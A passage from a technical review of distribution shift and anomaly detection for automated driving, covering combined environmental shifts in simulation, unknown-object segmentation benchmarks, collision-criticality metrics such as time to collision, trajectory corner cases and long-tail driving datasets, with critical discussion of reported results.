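The study also shows why a statistical test is a poor measure of how much two datasets differ. On artificial data, a test based on the Wasserstein distance gave the same p-value, 0.016, for a small local difference and a large general one. The study estimated p-values by reshuffling the data several dozen times, and with 60 shuffles no p-value can be lower than 1/61, or about 0.016. Such a p-value can establish that two datasets differ, but developers need the distance or the classifier's accuracy to judge by how much.

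### Do the losses add up?

A car that goes from a sunny country road to a city at night undergoes two shifts at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested such combinations in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They described each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). They trained steering models in one environment, then changed one, two or three factors. A drive succeeded if the car completed 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without an event such as leaving the road or colliding.

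The table shows the average loss of success across models. The last column adds up the losses from the single changes.

| Change | Average loss | Sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% | |
| Day to night | 31.0% | |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% | |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% | |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% | |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% | |
| Urban and night | 28.6% | 62.2% |
| Urban, rain and animals | 22.3% | 48.3% |

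The losses from separate shifts clearly do not add up to the loss when the shifts are combined. A city at night was slightly easier than either a city by day or a country road at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness removes. Other combinations were very hard, and going from spring to summer and from day to night caused a loss of 81.0%. But only a model trained in spring can be tested on that change, so the 81.0% and the 28.6% come from different models, which may explain some of the contrast.

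Results for a single model avoid this problem but raise another. A model that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, succeeded in every drive in its training environment, a dry rural road on a summer day. Its success rate was 92.1% at night and 60.6% in the city by day. If the two losses added up, its success rate in the city at night would have been about 53%, but it was 84.8%, and in the city in the rain it was 80.7%. Darkness and rain are unlikely to both make city driving so much easier. Since the simulator relies on recorded drives, the city recordings by day may come from more difficult streets. The experiment is designed to vary one factor at a time, but it can't hold the road constant as Foggy Cityscapes does.

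The small effect of rain should also be interpreted cautiously, because the rain was moderate, whereas ACDC contains only intense rain, and staying on the road for seven seconds is much easier than labelling every pixel. The same BLIP-2 model succeeded in 99.1% of drives on snowy rural roads, although segmentation networks have trouble separating road from sidewalk in snow.

Pretrained models helped here as much as they do on ACDC. A small network averaged 57.2% over all the changed environments without pretrained features and 88.5% with BLIP-2. But BLIP-2 took 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. Features from an earlier version of DINO gave 84.0% and took about 40 milliseconds per image.

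More varied training data also helped, sometimes in settings the added data didn't cover. When Mallak and Maalouf added recordings of rural roads at night to the BLIP-2 model's training data, its success rate in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. In the model's original environment, the rate fell from 100% to 98.3%.

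## What happens when an object or its placement is unfamiliar?

A bear in a residential street changes only a small part of the image, whereas fog changes all of it. The road, the houses and the parked cars look like the training data, so the network can label them as usual. But it must also label the bear's pixels, and none of its classes fits.

### Why a closed list of classes hides unknown objects

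A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes uses the softmax formula to turn its 19 class scores at each pixel into probabilities. These probabilities always add up to one, which leaves none for objects outside the 19 classes. They also depend only on the differences between the scores. If person scores 6, car scores 1 and the other 17 classes score 0, the probability of person is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if all 19 scores were 10 points lower because no class fitted well. A high probability therefore means only that one class fits better than the other 18. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger that a network labelled as a person with high confidence.

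A car would probably brake for a tiger labelled as a person, but not for lost cargo labelled as road.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, often miss unknown objects. If the training images contain dogs but annotators drew no boxes around them, training treats the dogs as background. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual treatment of unknown objects. The detector learns to ignore dogs, even though it has processed many images of them.

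### Four benchmarks for unknown objects

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) published the first dataset devoted to small hazards and lost cargo on the road. They placed 37 types of object, including a wooden pallet and a football, on streets in Germany and recorded 112 sequences with a stereo camera. They annotated 2,104 frames, one in every ten. Nine of the objects appear only in the test sequences.

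One stereo-camera detector needs no list of object classes. It tests whether each small patch of the image fits a roughly level surface or an upright one better. For each option, it finds the slope and distance that best map the patch from the left image onto the right one, then measures the remaining difference. If the upright surface fits sufficiently better, it classifies the patch as an obstacle. The method can detect objects 5 cm high from 20 metres away, but it needs visible texture, and stereo measurements become less accurate with distance.

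Fishyscapes tests networks trained on Cityscapes. One part has 375 images from Lost and Found, excluding sequences where the hazard is a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. Another part, Static, has 1,030 Cityscapes images with pasted objects from 12 other classes, such as cows and sofas. For a third part, Web, Blum and colleagues planned to paste in new objects from the internet every three months so that developers couldn't tune their methods to a fixed set.

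*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 web images with 26 types of unknown object, which can appear anywhere in the image. Its RoadObstacle21 set has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road ahead, and scoring ignores everything outside the road. The test labels are not public.

The CODA dataset contains 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets, with 5,937 objects in 34 classes. An object qualifies if it could block the car and either belongs to a new class or is an unfamiliar example of a common one. To search a million scenes from one of the datasets, Li and colleagues grouped lidar points above the ground into clusters. They removed clusters that a segmentation network labelled as background, then those that a detector recognised as common objects. People checked the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept 1,057.

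The best standard detector had an average recall of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on its ordinary test data. This measure averages recall over increasingly strict requirements for how well a box must fit the object. Under the loosest requirement, the detector found 23.2% of the objects in CODA. An "open-world" detector, which can label an object as unknown, had an average recall of 3.4% for new classes. These figures are low partly because the search discarded objects that another detector had already recognised. But even on 309 scenes that people selected without the search software, a standard detector found only 8.3% of the large objects when its boxes needed an IoU of at least 0.5, and 28.8% when they needed at least 0.3. The search software, used as a detector, found 44.9% and 63.9% at the same thresholds.

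The other benchmarks mostly use average precision (AP) over pixels, because unknown objects cover so little of the image. In the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, they cover about 0.3% of the scored pixels, or 3,000 in a million. A detector that detects 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 2,850 abnormal pixels and 49,850 normal ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Its AP will be low, although its AUROC can still be high.

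### Scoring pixels and regions

The simplest detector uses one minus the highest class probability as the anomaly score. The tiger-like pixel with a probability of 0.95 for person would score only 0.05. Blum and colleagues tested this method on Lost and Found, where it had an AP of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

Other pixel-wise methods performed better but made the network less accurate on ordinary images. A Bayesian method, which compares repeated runs of the network, raised AP to 9.8%, but it required retraining that lowered the network's mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images from 80.3% to 73.8%. The best method on Lost and Found, which trains the network to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, reached 34.3% AP but lowered mIoU to 70.5%.

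A third approach leaves the segmentation network unchanged and estimates how common its internal features are in the training data. Its best version had an AP of 78.9% on the first set of pasted web objects and 41.9% on the next set, after Blum and colleagues improved the blending. It scored only 4.3% on the real objects of Lost and Found, so it was probably reacting in part to traces of the pasting.

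Developers can also train a network with examples of outliers.

1. They collect images of objects outside the 19 classes, or cut out such objects and paste them into street scenes.
2. On ordinary pixels, they train the network to give the correct class as usual.
3. On outlier pixels, they train it to give all 19 classes the same probability, 1/19.
4. In use, the anomaly score is the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is near zero when one class dominates and reaches log 19, or 2.94, when all are equal.

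In the tests by Chan and colleagues, this method had an AP of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0% for the simplest detector. But AP is calculated over pixels, so large objects dominate it. When an object counted as found only if the overlap exceeded 0.5, the method missed 115 of 262 objects and reported 421 false ones.

Newer networks score regions. They propose a set of masks, each with a coverage value m between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a probability c for each class. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, combine these into the anomaly score

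s = 1 − max_k Σ_q c_qk m_q,

where q runs over the masks. Suppose one mask covers a pixel of a car with m = 0.95 and gives the class car a probability of 0.98. The score is 1 − 0.93, or 0.07. If the only mask on a pixel of a bear has m = 0.3 and gives person a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.82. Coverage values needn't add up to one, so the network can leave a pixel unclaimed, which the softmax over 19 classes doesn't allow.

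In LARAD, an extra branch of the network then examines only image patches that score above 0.1 and outlines the unknown object. Mu and colleagues train only this branch, so the network's accuracy on the ordinary classes doesn't change. The whole process takes 0.073 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in that time.

### Detectors that use words

Vision-language models such as CLIP can match image regions with object names. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length, and is trained on pairs of images and texts to bring the lists of matching pairs closer together. A detector can then compare a region of the street with the names of the known classes and flag the region if no name is close. Alternatively, developers can add the names of objects that might turn up, such as "bear" or "pallet".

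*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.0% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes when the prompts name such objects, without retraining. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), adding language features to an existing region-based method raised its AP on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points. *ALOOD* (2026) applies CLIP's text representations to objects in lidar data.

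A general word can also work as a prompt for detecting unfamiliar objects. In outdoor tests described in *VLA-R* (2025), the system used the prompt "obstacle" to detect bricks, stone structures and stump-like shapes that it had not been trained to find. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the prompt fails.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives AP in percent. The first two columns of figures come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and the last from comparisons by Mu and colleagues.

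| Benchmark | Simplest detector | Best at launch | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 1.8 | 34.3 | 93.6 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 12.9 | 62.1 | 98.0 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 | 85.5 | 96.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 | 85.1 | 95.3 |

LARAD has the best recorded results on Static and RoadAnomaly21. PixOOD, a pixel-wise method from 2026, has the best on Lost and Found, and MultiShiftSeg, from 2024, has the best on RoadObstacle21.

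The first row probably exaggerates the progress. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.1% for its own method on Lost and Found, but it also lists 40.3% for the simplest detector, for which Blum and colleagues had measured 1.8%. The scoring rule is the same, so this difference must come from the network or the test images. The last two rows are more reliable because the organisers score every method against the same secret labels.

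LARAD's false-alarm rate on RoadObstacle21 is 0.07% when it detects 95% of the obstacle pixels. In a two-megapixel image, that is about 570 road pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles, compared with an average of about 2,500 actual obstacle pixels. This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but if those 570 pixels were adjacent, they could still look like a small obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily.

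Mu and colleagues show that LARAD sometimes flags distant mountains, which do not appear in its training images. RoadAnomaly21 excludes mountains from scoring, so these false alarms would not lower LARAD's result there. LARAD is also weaker on small, isolated objects, with an average precision of 77.8% on Lost and Found.

### A familiar object in the wrong place

A network may correctly label a fallen tree in the road as vegetation, with high confidence. A detector based on uncertainty would then miss the problem. To detect it, a model must learn how often each class occurs in given surroundings. One possible score is −log p(class | surroundings). Suppose vegetation makes up one in three regions beside the road in the training data, but only one in 10,000 regions enclosed by road. A tree would then score 1.1 beside the road and 9.2 when enclosed by road.

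In a moving car, the model must represent the surroundings relative to the road, because a pixel that shows asphalt now may show a hedge after the next turn. *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (2025) presents a method that learns from long observation what normally happens at each location in a video, which suits a fixed camera better than a moving car. The method groups locations with similar activity because hundreds of small areas would each have too few examples.

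Mu and colleagues tried to train detectors directly to recognize objects in unusual places. They argue that most detectors look for unfamiliar textures and so miss a traffic cone in the lane if cones are common at the roadside. They cut background objects out of Cityscapes images, moved them onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly, an older set of web images, from 92.1% to 94.1%.

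This result doesn't show that the network can detect unfamiliar placement, because the test images contain mainly unknown objects. A direct test would compare the scores for the same cone in the lane and at the roadside.

The car could also detect a fallen tree without such a judgement, using a stereo or lidar method that finds anything that sticks up from the road, whatever its class.

A picture of a person on a billboard looks like a person, so software needs more information to tell it from a real one. Size and distance can reveal the difference. The Lost and Found camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres appears 2,300 × 1.7 / 50, or 78, pixels high. A four-metre figure on a billboard at the same distance appears 184 pixels high. Software that assumes the figure is 1.7 metres tall would place it 21 metres away, while lidar or stereo would measure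 50 metres.

### Familiar objects in unusual numbers

To recognise a demonstration, a model has to count people, so it must separate individuals, many of whom are partly hidden behind others. Semantic segmentation can't do this because it gives everyone the same label, so a dense crowd becomes one large region.

It also needs a suitable estimate of the normal number. Cityscapes averages 7.0 people per finely annotated image. If people appeared independently at that rate, only about one image in 22,500 would contain 20 or more. On a shopping street with an average of 20, more than half of images would. A single threshold for the whole city would therefore either raise constant alarms on the shopping street or miss a small crowd on a quiet road.

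*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) compared two ways of setting a detector's threshold on ship traffic. With one global threshold, the detector flagged 234 of about 108,000 cases as collective anomalies. With a separate threshold for each context, it flagged 292, and only 156 cases were flagged both times. Many of the alarms therefore depend on how "context" is defined, though the counts don't show which set is more accurate.

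### Why placement and number have few benchmarks

The usual definition of an anomaly excludes familiar objects in unfamiliar situations. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 datasets in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* and found that most define an anomaly as anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Those classes include trees and people, so a fallen tree or a crowd doesn't count as an anomaly. For this reason, the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found excludes children and bicycles. RoadObstacle21's definition covers any object on the road, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also unknown objects.

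Such cases are also hard to record, because researchers have to place objects on the road by hand, can't stage dangerous situations in traffic, and would need hundreds of participants for a demonstration. Pasting objects into images is easier, but Bogdoll and colleagues point out that an object in an implausible place could appear in reality on a billboard. Crowds are also hard to score because no single pixel of a demonstration is abnormal. Pixel-wise AP therefore doesn't apply, and a benchmark would need a label for the whole image and an agreed threshold.

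Simulation avoids some of these difficulties. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* describes software that turns machine-readable descriptions into simulated scenarios for every level of the Breitenstein scheme. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated benchmark with 178 unusual objects, including trees that fall over. These caused traffic jams, so the developers rerouted the other cars to let the test car reach the objects. An object in the wrong place on a real street may likewise lead to an unusual number of cars.

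### Is a bear still unknown to a model trained on the web?

The Cityscapes network has no class for bears, and its training data presumably contain no images of them. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of captioned images that almost certainly includes bears. "Unknown" can therefore mean that an object is missing from the driving system's list of classes or from the model's training data. For a system built on CLIP, a bear is unknown only in the first sense.

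*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* uses the second sense, since under its definition something stops being a corner case once it is in the training data. By that standard, most animals and household objects are not corner cases for a model trained on web data. A model such as DINOv2 is an intermediate case because it learns from unlabeled images, so it has probably processed pictures of bears but has not learned a name for them.

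A car may fail to detect even a familiar object. Web photographs usually show a bear large and in focus, but with the Lost and Found camera, a bear one metre wide is only 23 pixels wide at 100 metres, and it may be dark. Some hazards, such as a torn piece of a lorry's load, have no obvious name to put in a prompt. A model may also be able to name an object but not find it. Li and colleagues used CLIP to suggest labels for the objects in CODA, but lidar clusters, existing annotations and people had already located them.

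Training on web images also changes what the benchmarks measure. LARAD starts from DINOv2, which was trained on such images, so its 96.6% on RoadAnomaly21 mostly reflects how well it separates objects outside the Cityscapes list from those on it. The score is weak evidence of how well LARAD detects objects that the network has never encountered. The images in RoadAnomaly21 also come from the web, so a large model may have trained on some of them, though not on the secret labels for them.

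Bogdoll and colleagues want the training data to define what is normal, and they supply simulated training data without the unusual objects. The objects are guaranteed to be new only if developers train a network from scratch, which would give up the advantages of training on web data. Bogdoll and colleagues also warn that a detector can miss an anomaly because its training data made the object seem normal. This matters if the car relies on an alarm for unfamiliar objects and a bear is too familiar to trigger it, but not if the system recognises the bear and brakes.

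Being able to label a tree isn't enough for a model to detect that the tree is in the wrong place. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language models have no explicit mechanism for judging spatial relations, but don't test this claim. Larger models that can answer questions about a whole image may do better, and a benchmark of familiar objects in the wrong places would be a good way to find out.

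## When does a sequence of frames become a dangerous scenario?

A single image can show a hazard such as a fallen tree or a bear, but some dangers only become apparent across several images. When a person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer, the images just before and just after may both look ordinary. The first shows a street with a trailer, and the second shows a pedestrian on the road, as at any crossing. The danger comes from the sudden change and the short time the car has to react.

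### What a single frame leaves out

A single camera image shows where a car is, but not whether or how fast it is moving. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a small car parked at right angles to the others to fit into a tight space. From a distance it appears to be pulling out into the street, and only later images show that it is standing still. Intentions are even harder to recognise, because a driver about to cut in without signalling looks much like one who will stay in the next lane.

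Whether a car has broken a rule may depend on information that isn't in its trajectory. Rösch and colleagues point out that a car running a red light can follow the same path as a car that obeys the rules. To tell them apart, software needs the colour of the light at the moment the car crosses the line. A single image of a car in the middle of the junction under a red light isn't enough, because the car may have entered on green.

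### Time to collision

The usual measure of how close a collision is, time to collision (TTC), dates from 1972. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it for two road users as the shortest time after which their predicted positions coincide,

TTC = min { t ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t), p₂(t)) = 0 },

where p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the positions predicted for t seconds from now and d is the distance between them. If the predictions never coincide, TTC is infinite. A common prediction is that both road users keep their present speed and direction. TTC therefore describes a single moment but requires speeds, and a camera needs at least two images to measure those.

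Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian appears in its lane 20 metres ahead. The time to collision (TTC) is 20/13.9, or about 1.4 seconds. Braking to a stop from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), or about 12 metres at 8 m/s². The car also travels 13.9 metres for every second before the brakes act.

| Delay before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
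|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 16 m | Stops 4 m short of the pedestrian |
| 0.57 s | 20 m | Stops just in time |
| 1.0 s | 26 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |

The time to brake is the longest delay that still avoids the collision, here 0.57 seconds. It can differ between situations with the same TTC. At 25 km/h with the pedestrian 10 metres away, TTC is again 1.4 seconds, but the car needs only 3 metres to stop, so it can wait one second before braking. If a developer sets one TTC threshold for all speeds, the car will therefore brake too late at high speed or too early at low speed.

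### What time to collision misses

Time-to-collision (TTC) works well when one car is closing in on another from behind. In other plainly dangerous situations it is often infinite, and Westhofen and colleagues review several measures that cover these cases.

| Measure | Definition | Example where TTC is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it | Two cars cross a junction 0.3 s apart |
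| Distance of closest encounter | Smallest predicted distance between the two | A car passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare |
| Time headway | Time until a car reaches the present position of the car ahead | A car follows 10 m behind another, both at 100 km/h |
| Worst time to collision | Shortest TTC over all movements that either could make | A pedestrian stands at the kerb and might step out |

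These measures also have drawbacks. Post-encroachment time can be measured only after both cars have passed, although predicted versions exist. Worst time to collision covers the pedestrian at the kerb, but on a busy shopping street nearly everyone would presumably count as a threat.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on simulated accidents. When time to collision (TTC) marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. A related measure, time to accident, found 97% of them, but only 9% of its alarms were correct.

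Their own measure assumes that a pedestrian can change direction at any moment. It checks whether the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s overlaps with the area the car could reach. It also counts as critical every pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. This raised the share of critical pedestrians found to 45%, with 96% of alarms correct.

There is no agreed standard for which pedestrians are critical, so these figures depend on how Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled the data. They based the labels on existing measures, including TTC itself, and on the areas road users could reach. Their new measure uses similar areas, which may give it an advantage. They also trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, to predict the labels for all road users. It reached an F1 score of 0.94, but they chose its alarm threshold on the test data,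 so the score is probably somewhat too high.

The classification into risky, novel and anomalous scenarios doesn't set a threshold for danger. Suppose a car at 50 km/h approaches a cyclist riding at 20 km/h in the same lane. The gap closes at 8.3 m/s, so the time to collision is 3.6 seconds at 30 metres and 3 seconds at 25. If the threshold is 3 seconds, this familiar approach changes from ordinary driving to a risky scenario within those five metres.

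### Detection by prediction error

TTC requires software that has already found both road users and measured their speeds. The frame-prediction detector by Bolte and colleagues instead looks for surprises in the video. It adds up its prediction errors on pixels of the mobile classes as

s = Σ eᵢ² (1 − hᵢ/(H − 1)),

where eᵢ is the error in brightness at pixel i, hᵢ is the pixel's row counted from the bottom of the image, and H is the number of rows. The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row, because objects lower in the image are usually closer. In an image with 256 rows, an error of 20 brightness steps in row 64 adds 400 × 0.75, or 300, to the sum. The detector then rescales the sums so that the lowest in the video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

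Fine detail is hard to predict and caused large errors even in ordinary scenes, so Bolte and colleagues blurred the predicted and real images before comparing them. On a demonstration video from the Cityscapes dataset, the detector produced high scores when the car ahead turned right and the test car moved left to pass it, when a woman crossed the street in a bend, and when an oncoming car came close. The score was highest for the woman crossing. No labelled dataset of such events existed at the time, so they could not measure how many the detector missed.

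Because of the rescaling, some frame scores 1 even in a completely uneventful video. The score helps pick out the most surprising minutes of a long recording, but use in a moving car requires a fixed scale. A pixel's row is also a crude substitute for distance, and Bolte and colleagues suggest using lidar to estimate a TTC for each pixel instead.

Another weakness is that the sum runs over pixels, so the pedestrian behind the trailer adds little to it when only an arm is visible, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest training networks to prioritize vulnerable road users who appear at the edge of the view, so that a few visible pixels are enough.

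Frame prediction is least suited to detecting risky scenarios, although Breitenstein and colleagues recommend it for them too. If the training videos include many cars overtaking cyclists, a good model will predict the next frame accurately even when the gap is dangerously small. A detector for such cases also needs to measure distance or time.

### Unusual trajectories and their causes

Rösch and colleagues apply the idea of a corner case to trajectories instead of images, defining it as a highly relevant trajectory that is usually also very rare and anomalous. Relevance depends on other road users, the surroundings, the traffic rules and, above all, the task.

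Their example is a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. If the nearest car is 300 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, it has about 22 seconds to react. Her trajectory is rare, but it becomes a corner case for safe driving only when the car is close. For a developer who wants to train a better model of pedestrian movement, the same trajectory is relevant at any distance.

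They then sort corner cases by the stage at which the road user who caused them made an error in processing information, and by the data needed to detect them. The stages are the same for humans and automated vehicles.

| Stage | Example | Data needed besides the road user's own trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Driving the wrong way down a one-way street after overlooking a sign | Surroundings |
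| Decision making | A near collision while merging under time pressure | Other trajectories |
| Goal and risk tolerance | Deliberately taking another driver's right of way | Other trajectories and surroundings |
| Execution | Scraping an obstacle while parking | Surroundings |
| Body | A burst tyre | None |
| Knowledge | Taking a pedestrian who looks away at a crosswalk to be yielding | Other trajectories |
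| Environment | Skidding on ice and nearly colliding | Other trajectories |

Each of these seven stages has four categories, one for each combination of data, which makes 28. Limited attention or computing power, errors in recording the trajectory, and errors in the map data add one category each, for a total of 31.

A single event often fits several stages. If a driver blinded by the low winter sun fails to yield to another car, the cause could be the environment, the driver's perception or a willingness to approach the junction too fast. Rösch and colleagues therefore suggest assigning several categories where necessary. They acknowledge that it is often impossible to infer a lack of knowledge or attention from trajectories alone.

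In one of their own examples, they found forbidden U-turns in 13 hours of recordings from a junction in Braunschweig by drawing virtual lines across the entry and exit and searching for trajectories that crossed both. They assign these U-turns to the knowledge stage, but the trajectory would be the same whether the driver overlooked the sign or ignored it.

### Detecting shifts in motion prediction

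A trajectory prediction model can also encounter a distribution shift, for example in a city where people drive differently. The most direct way to detect this is to compare the model's prediction with what happens next, but by then a warning may be too late. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids this delay by testing the model on movements the car has already recorded.

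1. They keep the part of the trained model that encodes a trajectory and its surroundings, without changing it.
2. They split each recorded past trajectory into an earlier and a later half.
3. They train an additional network, the decoder, to predict the later half from the encoded earlier half.
4. In use, they compare this prediction with the recorded later half and calculate the loss, which measures how poorly the two match.
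5. They calculate the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly it would change if the inputs to the decoder's last layer changed slightly. The size of the gradient is the score.

A simplified case suggests why the gradient can be more informative than the loss. Suppose the decoder predicts a position μ with standard deviation σ, and the real position is x. Leaving out a constant, the loss is (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ, and the size of its gradient with respect to μ is |x − μ|/σ². For an error of one metre and a σ of 2 metres, the loss is 0.82 and the gradient is 0.25. If the decoder makes the same error more confidently, with a σ of 0.5 metres, the loss rises only to 1.31, while the gradient rises sixteenfold to 4.

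De Vita and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of recorded traffic, Shifts and Argoverse, and in a driving simulator. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test | Unfamiliar cases | Best other method | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 0.568 | 0.710 |
| Argoverse | Right turns | 0.610 | 0.713 |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 0.552 | 0.703 |
| Argoverse | High speeds | 0.708 | 0.792 |
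| Simulator, merging | Collision one second later | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Simulator, intersection | Collision one second later | 0.679 | 0.961 |
| Simulator, roundabout | Collision one second later | 0.911 | 0.958 |

On Shifts, the loss alone had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.71 is a clear improvement, but a randomly chosen familiar case still scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 29% of the time. For Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues created the shift themselves by removing one type of movement from the training data. The results varied between runs, and unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. A developer can't set an alarm threshold without knowing in advance whether unfamiliar trajectories will have larger or smaller gradients.

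The simulator results are much better, but the test was also easier. The decoder learned from 10,000 drives without a collision, and every "unfamiliar" drive in the test ended in a collision. In Shifts, a car in a new city may be driving safely. In terms of the five-level scheme, Shifts mostly tests for novelty, while the simulator tests for novelty and danger together.

The score takes three to four milliseconds to calculate, so it hardly adds to the delay. A warning one second before impact still leaves little time to brake. At 50 km/h, a stationary obstacle is then 13.9 metres away and the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it must begin braking within 0.13 seconds.

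### Datasets of rare scenarios

Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous scenarios. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes. Several teams have therefore collected the rare remaining cases, called the "long tail", separately.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe 4,021 such segments, each 20 seconds long, released by the driverless taxi operator Waymo. To estimate how rare the events are, they applied their search to 6.4 million miles of driving. Rules and a language model selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the total. The 11 categories include cut-ins, debris and animals, and pedestrians who are hard to see because of obstructions or weather.

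The dataset tests end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Xu and colleagues did not want to rely on TTC for scoring, partly because it is hard to measure for something like a flock of birds. Instead, people chose the moment when each event becomes visible and rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's path receives the rating of a nearby rated path, and the score falls quickly with distance,

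score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0),

where r is the distance from the rated path divided by a tolerance. At 40 km/h or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. A model that is 1.5 metres to one side of a path rated 10 at both times scores 3.2 and 10, or 6.6 on average. The lowest possible score is 4.

The best model that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, Poutine, scored 7.99. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the record was 8.14 by October 2026. These scores are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because raters start at 10 and normally deduct only two points for a safety problem. A path with one such problem can still receive an 8.

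Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, using 151 of the Waymo scenarios. People compared each planned path with the one an expert driver took and judged whether it added a threat. It did in 65% of cases for their own version of Poutine and 51% for another planner, RAP. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat. "Threat" here includes poor driving quality, and only 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's added a collision threat. Poutine's paths were nevertheless closer to the expert's on average, so average distance is a poor guide to safety too.

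Wagner and colleagues published another 1,000 rare scenarios, including accidents, road closures and overtaking at high speed. They tested models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The best of these deviated from the reference path by 2.5 metres on average, compared with 10 metres for the best model without written reasoning. However, one reasoning model did worse than all the others. The planned path matched every action in the written reasoning in only 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model.

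The dataset *nuReasoning* (2026) also focuses on reasoning in rare situations. Another dataset, *OpenLongTail* (2026), generates additional driving video and uses Waymo's recordings only for testing.

### Is a familiar danger a perception problem?

A risky scenario is by definition one that the training data cover. If a car overtakes a cyclist too closely, its cameras may have worked and its network may have recognised the cyclist. The error then lies in the planned path, so it seems odd to call this a distribution shift in perception.

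Wagner and colleagues argue that decisions in rare situations, not perception, have long been the bottleneck in automated driving. Their results give this some support. When a model's written reasoning and its path disagreed, the reasoning usually described the better action. In these cases, the model had apparently extracted enough information from the images to identify it.

Rösch and colleagues also treat a hidden road user as a planning problem. In one of their simulated accidents, a bus lets a cyclist pass, and the driver of a car beside the bus cannot see the cyclist and hits them. They attribute the accident to decision making because a driver should expect someone with right of way to emerge from behind a bus.

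This judgement about who should have acted differently is reasonable, but perception still matters. The planner can slow down for a hidden area only if perception detects that the bus is blocking the view. The first view of the cyclist may also show only a front wheel, which a detector trained mostly on complete cyclists could miss even if the scenario is familiar to the planner.

Perception and planning also share the available time. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car has 0.57 seconds before it must brake. If the software receives ten images per second and needs three to confirm a pedestrian, 0.2 seconds pass between the first image and the third. That leaves 0.37 seconds for all computation and for the brakes to respond. A planner that slows to 30 km/h beside the trailer extends the 0.57 seconds to 1.9, which allows for much slower perception.

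Engineers can separate the two contributions by repeating the scenario in a simulator and giving the planner the exact position of every visible road user without delay. If the car still hits the pedestrian, better perception of what is visible would not have been enough, and the planner should have approached more slowly. If the car stops in time, faster or more accurate perception would have prevented the collision, although driving more slowly might have too.

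## Should a hard case be defined by examples, training data or expected error?

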